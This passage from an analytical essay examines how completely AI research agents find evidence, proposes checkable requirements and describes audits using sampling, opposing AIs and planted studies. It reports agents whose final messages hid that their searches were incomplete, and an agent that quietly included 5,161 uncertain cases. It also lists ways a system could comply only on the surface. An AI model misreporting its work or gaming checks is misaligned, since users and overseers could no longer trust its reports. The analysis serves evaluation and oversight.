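*TaxoBench* (2026) scored research agents against the papers that experts had cited. The best of seven agents found 21% of those papers. In a later test of three newer agents, the highest figure was 25%, and those agents raised recall mainly by listing more papers, which lowered precision. These low figures partly reflect the use of expert citations as the answer key. If the experts cited selectively, the benchmark would penalize an agent for finding relevant papers they had ignored and reward it for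 copying their bias.

*DRBench Pro* (2026) divides coverage into breadth and depth. On a subset of 24 cases, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research scored 48% for breadth and 58% for depth. The study also ran one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, with two sets of research software, and overall coverage differed by 12 percentage points. A coverage requirement would therefore have to apply to the whole system, including its search tools.

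Coverage scores also don't measure whether the missing studies are favourable. In the migraine example, an answer that cites all five favourable trials and one of the others covers 60% of the evidence but exaggerates the benefit. An answer that cites three of each has the same coverage and represents the benefit accurately. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) recommended measuring opposing viewpoints as well as coverage for this kind of reason.

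To get a complete key, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026), in *MExAS*, used ten closed collections in which every document already had a label. The collections held between 4,676 and 290,956 documents on medicine, law, programming and fact-checking, and about 5% were relevant to each question. The agents searched random halves of each collection, with these average results:

| System | Recall | Precision | Cost |
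|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 63% | 65% | $36 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 70% | 65% | $173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 61% | $317 |
| GPT-6-Luna reading every document | 81% | 44% | $29 |

The first three systems chose their own search methods. The two OpenAI agents usually read a small sample, wrote rules to filter the rest, and left most documents unread. On the full collections, their average recall fell to 48% and 53%. Claude usually divided the documents among dozens of helper models. The last system was a cheap model that had to read every document. It matched Claude's recall for less than a tenth of the cost, but more of what it returned was irrelevant.

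### From safeguards to requirements

The safeguards in a systematic review could become requirements for AI answers. Each requirement needs to produce something an outsider can check, because an AI system that developers reward for persuading people may learn to look thorough without being thorough.

| Requirement | What a checker could verify | How a system could comply emptily |
|---|---|---|
| Declared scope | The answer states its question and sources, and claims nothing beyond them | Define the question so that inconvenient studies fall outside it |
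| Criteria fixed before retrieval | A dated copy is older than the first search and matches the rules applied | Choose criteria to suit results the model learned in training |
| Search log | The logged queries return similar records when someone reruns them | Run many queries but omit a word that unfavourable studies use |
| Reasons for exclusion | Each rejected record has a reason that fits its text | Apply a true but trivial reason only to unwelcome studies |
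| Contrary evidence | The answer cites studies on the other side and describes them correctly | Cite the weakest opposing study and dismiss it |
| Certainty | The rating follows from a stated scale and reasons | Call everything uncertain, or rate welcome studies leniently |
| Search date | The log shows when each search ran | Run a new search of an index that nobody has updated |

Fixing the criteria in advance protects less than it seems to, because a model may have already learned the results of the main trials in training, much like a specialist who writes a review protocol after reading the studies. One remedy is for the user to approve the criteria. In ReviewPilot, the review system described earlier, researchers must confirm the criteria before screening starts, and the software keeps a copy of each confirmed version.

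Agents also make new rules during a task. In one MExAS test, Claude had to find every statement that contradicted its accompanying passage, and its helper models returned 5,161 cases marked "uncertain". Claude looked at 30 and then included all 5,161. A reviewer who did this would have to report it as a departure from the protocol.

The search log should come from the software that runs the searches, because a model's account may leave out the most important facts. In 184 of 200 runs, the OpenAI agents' final messages did not acknowledge that the search had not been exhaustive. Claude acknowledged that its results might be incomplete in 72 of 100 runs. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), another benchmark, argues that judging when a search is complete may be the most critical ability for such agents.

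If the log covers a fixed set of documents, readers can also use it to estimate how much the unread ones might matter. Xiao and colleagues give a formula for documents that an agent had no chance of opening. Suppose the agent could not reach 20% of the documents, and the rest have an average score of 0.3. The average for the whole set must then lie between 0.04 and 0.44, so the evidence still favours the claim. If the agent could not reach 40%, the range is −0.22 to 0.58, so the evidence could support either side.

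Software can catch some bad reasons for excluding studies. Xue and colleagues programmed ReviewPilot to flag an exclusion if the model's stated reason uses a rule that isn't in the criteria or a quotation that isn't in the record. This doesn't show whether the model applied its rules evenly. A checker could test that by taking a stated reason, such as "treatment under eight weeks", and looking for studies in the answer that should have been excluded for the same reason.

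An AI answer can meet a requirement to include contrary evidence and still mislead readers, for example by giving both sides equal space when 45 of 50 good trials agree. The requirement should therefore be that the cited studies reflect the balance of the evidence. Models also have trouble weighing conflicting studies. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026) gave models fixed sets of studies, so that poor searching could not affect the results, and found that they consistently underestimated how serious the conflicts were. Telling the models what kind of conflict they faced and how to handle it made their answers follow the instructions better on the surface. However, their scientific judgement did not reliably improve, and their answers became less consistent and less well grounded in the studies. Requiring a section on opposing evidence might have a similar effect.

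A certainty rating is hard to check in a single answer, but over many answers a checker could compare the ratings with later trials, as researchers could for GRADE. A system that calls everything uncertain would fail this check, because its ratings would not separate the claims that hold up from those that don't. But a system could meet all seven requirements and still give a wrong answer if the published trials are biased or fabricated.

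### Auditing the rejected records

A checker can look for omissions by sampling the records the system rejected. Suppose an answer cites 40 relevant studies, and the log shows that the system rejected 5,000 other records. If a checker reads 300 of the rejected records, chosen at random, and finds no relevant study, up to about 50 relevant studies could still remain among the 5,000.

If 1% of the rejects (50 records) were relevant, the chance of picking 300 irrelevant ones in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The check can therefore rule out a rate much above 1% with 95% confidence, but not a lower one. If the system did miss 50 studies, it found 40 of the 90 relevant studies, a recall of 44%.

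The 50 missing studies could reverse the conclusion. If 30 of the 40 cited studies favour a treatment, readers will see 75% support. But if all 50 missing studies are unfavourable, support across all 90 studies is 33%.

A larger sample narrows the range:

| Rejects checked, none relevant | Relevant studies that could remain | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (6%) | About 50 | 44% |
| 1,000 (20%) | 13 | 75% |
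| 3,160 (63%) | 2 | 95% |

To rule out three or more missed studies, the checker has to read about 63% of the rejected records. If those records contained three missed studies, each would have a 37% chance of being in the unread part, so the checker would have about a 5% chance (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37) of missing all three. At 30 seconds a record, the smallest check takes two and a half hours and the largest takes 26.

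These figures assume that the checker recognises every relevant study. A checker who overlooks 13% of them, as single screeners did in the trial described earlier, could read 300 rejects, find nothing, and still leave up to about 56 relevant studies undetected. The checker should also choose the sample after the answer is final. Checking only the records that the system rated as borderline would save time, but it would miss any unwelcome study that the system had given a very low score.

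The audit also covers only records that the search retrieved, so even reading all 5,000 rejects would not reveal a study that the search missed.

### Looking for what the search missed

A second, independent search can find studies that the first missed, and works best with different databases and a different method. In one MExAS task, an agent filtered out claims whose words matched their evidence, and so missed a claim that had swapped two reviewers' ratings. A second search with the same filter would miss it again, while a model that read the text might detect the swap. As with capture-recapture, two searches that tend to miss the same studies will look more complete than they are.

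A version that takes less work is to run the same agent twice, giving it the supporting documents first in one run and the opposing ones first in the other. If the answers disagree, at least one is unrepresentative. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both runs may have missed the same studies.

Another option is to ask an opposing AI for evidence that the answer left out. Both the WebGPT and GopherCite papers suggested this, drawing on a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. The main advantage is that recognising a relevant study is much easier than finding one. When Zhang and colleagues gave agents 100 documents to sort, half of them relevant, the agents' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 93% to 94%. When the agents had to find the relevant documents in a large collection, the best score was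 64%. A judge who could not search the literature alone can still read a study that the opponent found and decide whether it meets the criteria.

An opponent told to produce only contrary evidence can bias the answer in the other direction. In the migraine example, the answer cited four favourable trials and one unfavourable one. Such an opponent would add the four remaining unfavourable trials but not the fifth favourable one, and the average would fall from 1.6 days to 0.89, slightly below the true value of 1. Developers can avoid this by asking the opponent for any omitted trial that meets the criteria, whatever its result. They would also need to penalise irrelevant submissions, or the opponent could overwhelm the judge with them.

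An opponent that finds no omissions provides some reassurance, but only if it is good at finding them. Menick and colleagues suggest that a negative claim, such as that no US president was ever an AI researcher, could count as supported if an opponent fails to refute it. That would be a mistake if the opponent used the same search index as the first system or had learned the same misconceptions. Neither paper tested an opposing AI, and it is unclear how many omissions one would find.

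A tester could make that measurement by planting relevant studies in a private copy of the database and counting how many the system finds. If it finds 18 of 20, estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 99%. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 90%, the tester would have to plant 29 studies and have the system find them all. The tester could also use the planted studies to measure how many of the first system's omissions an opposing AI recovers.

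Planted studies can also test for citation bias. A tester could write pairs of studies with the same methods but opposite results, then put the two studies in each pair into separate but otherwise identical databases. If a system cites 18 of 20 favourable studies but only 10 of the 20 matching unfavourable ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The result depends on how closely the planted studies resemble real ones. Planted studies with clear abstracts and standard terms will be easier to find than an obscure report with its key result in a table, so a test that uses them will overestimate recall. A capable system might also recognise planted studies and handle them with unusual care. The tester must keep invented studies out of public databases, where other people could mistake them for real ones.

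### When completeness is worth the cost

An exhaustive search is most justified when one missing study could change a decision. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug has ever caused kidney failure needs the rare reports of it, and a lawyer may need every ruling that relies on a particular case. A claim that "no study has found" something also needs a thorough search, since one omitted study could disprove it. Completeness also matters more when there are few studies, when they disagree, or when many people will act on the answer.

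For other questions, a representative sample is enough. Suppose a reader wants to know what share of 2,000 comparable studies found a benefit. If the true share is 30%, a random sample of 400 will usually come within about four percentage points of it, so reading all 2,000 would add little.

Taking a random sample reduces the reading but not the searching, because someone must first list the studies to sample from. The top 20 search results are not a random sample, and neither are the studies that other authors cite most. Random samples also often miss rare events. If five of 2,000 studies report a serious harm, a random sample of 200 has a 59% chance of containing none of them.

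Cheap models have weakened the argument that reading everything costs too much. At the prices in the MExAS tests, a model like GPT-6-Luna could read 5,000 abstracts for a few dollars at most. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a stronger model recheck the records it kept to improve precision. Access to databases and full texts costs more, as does paying people to check the results. A user with a casual question will rarely want to pay for 26 hours of auditing.

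A workable rule could therefore let a system choose how much evidence to cover, as long as it states its choice in a form that a checker can test. If it says it covered "all 40 trials we could find, searched on 1 December", it would have to provide a search log and allow an audit of the rejected studies. For "a random 200 of 2,000 studies", it would have to provide the full list and a record of how it drew the sample. Offering "four examples" would require very little documentation, but the system couldn't then present its answer as a summary of the evidence as a whole.
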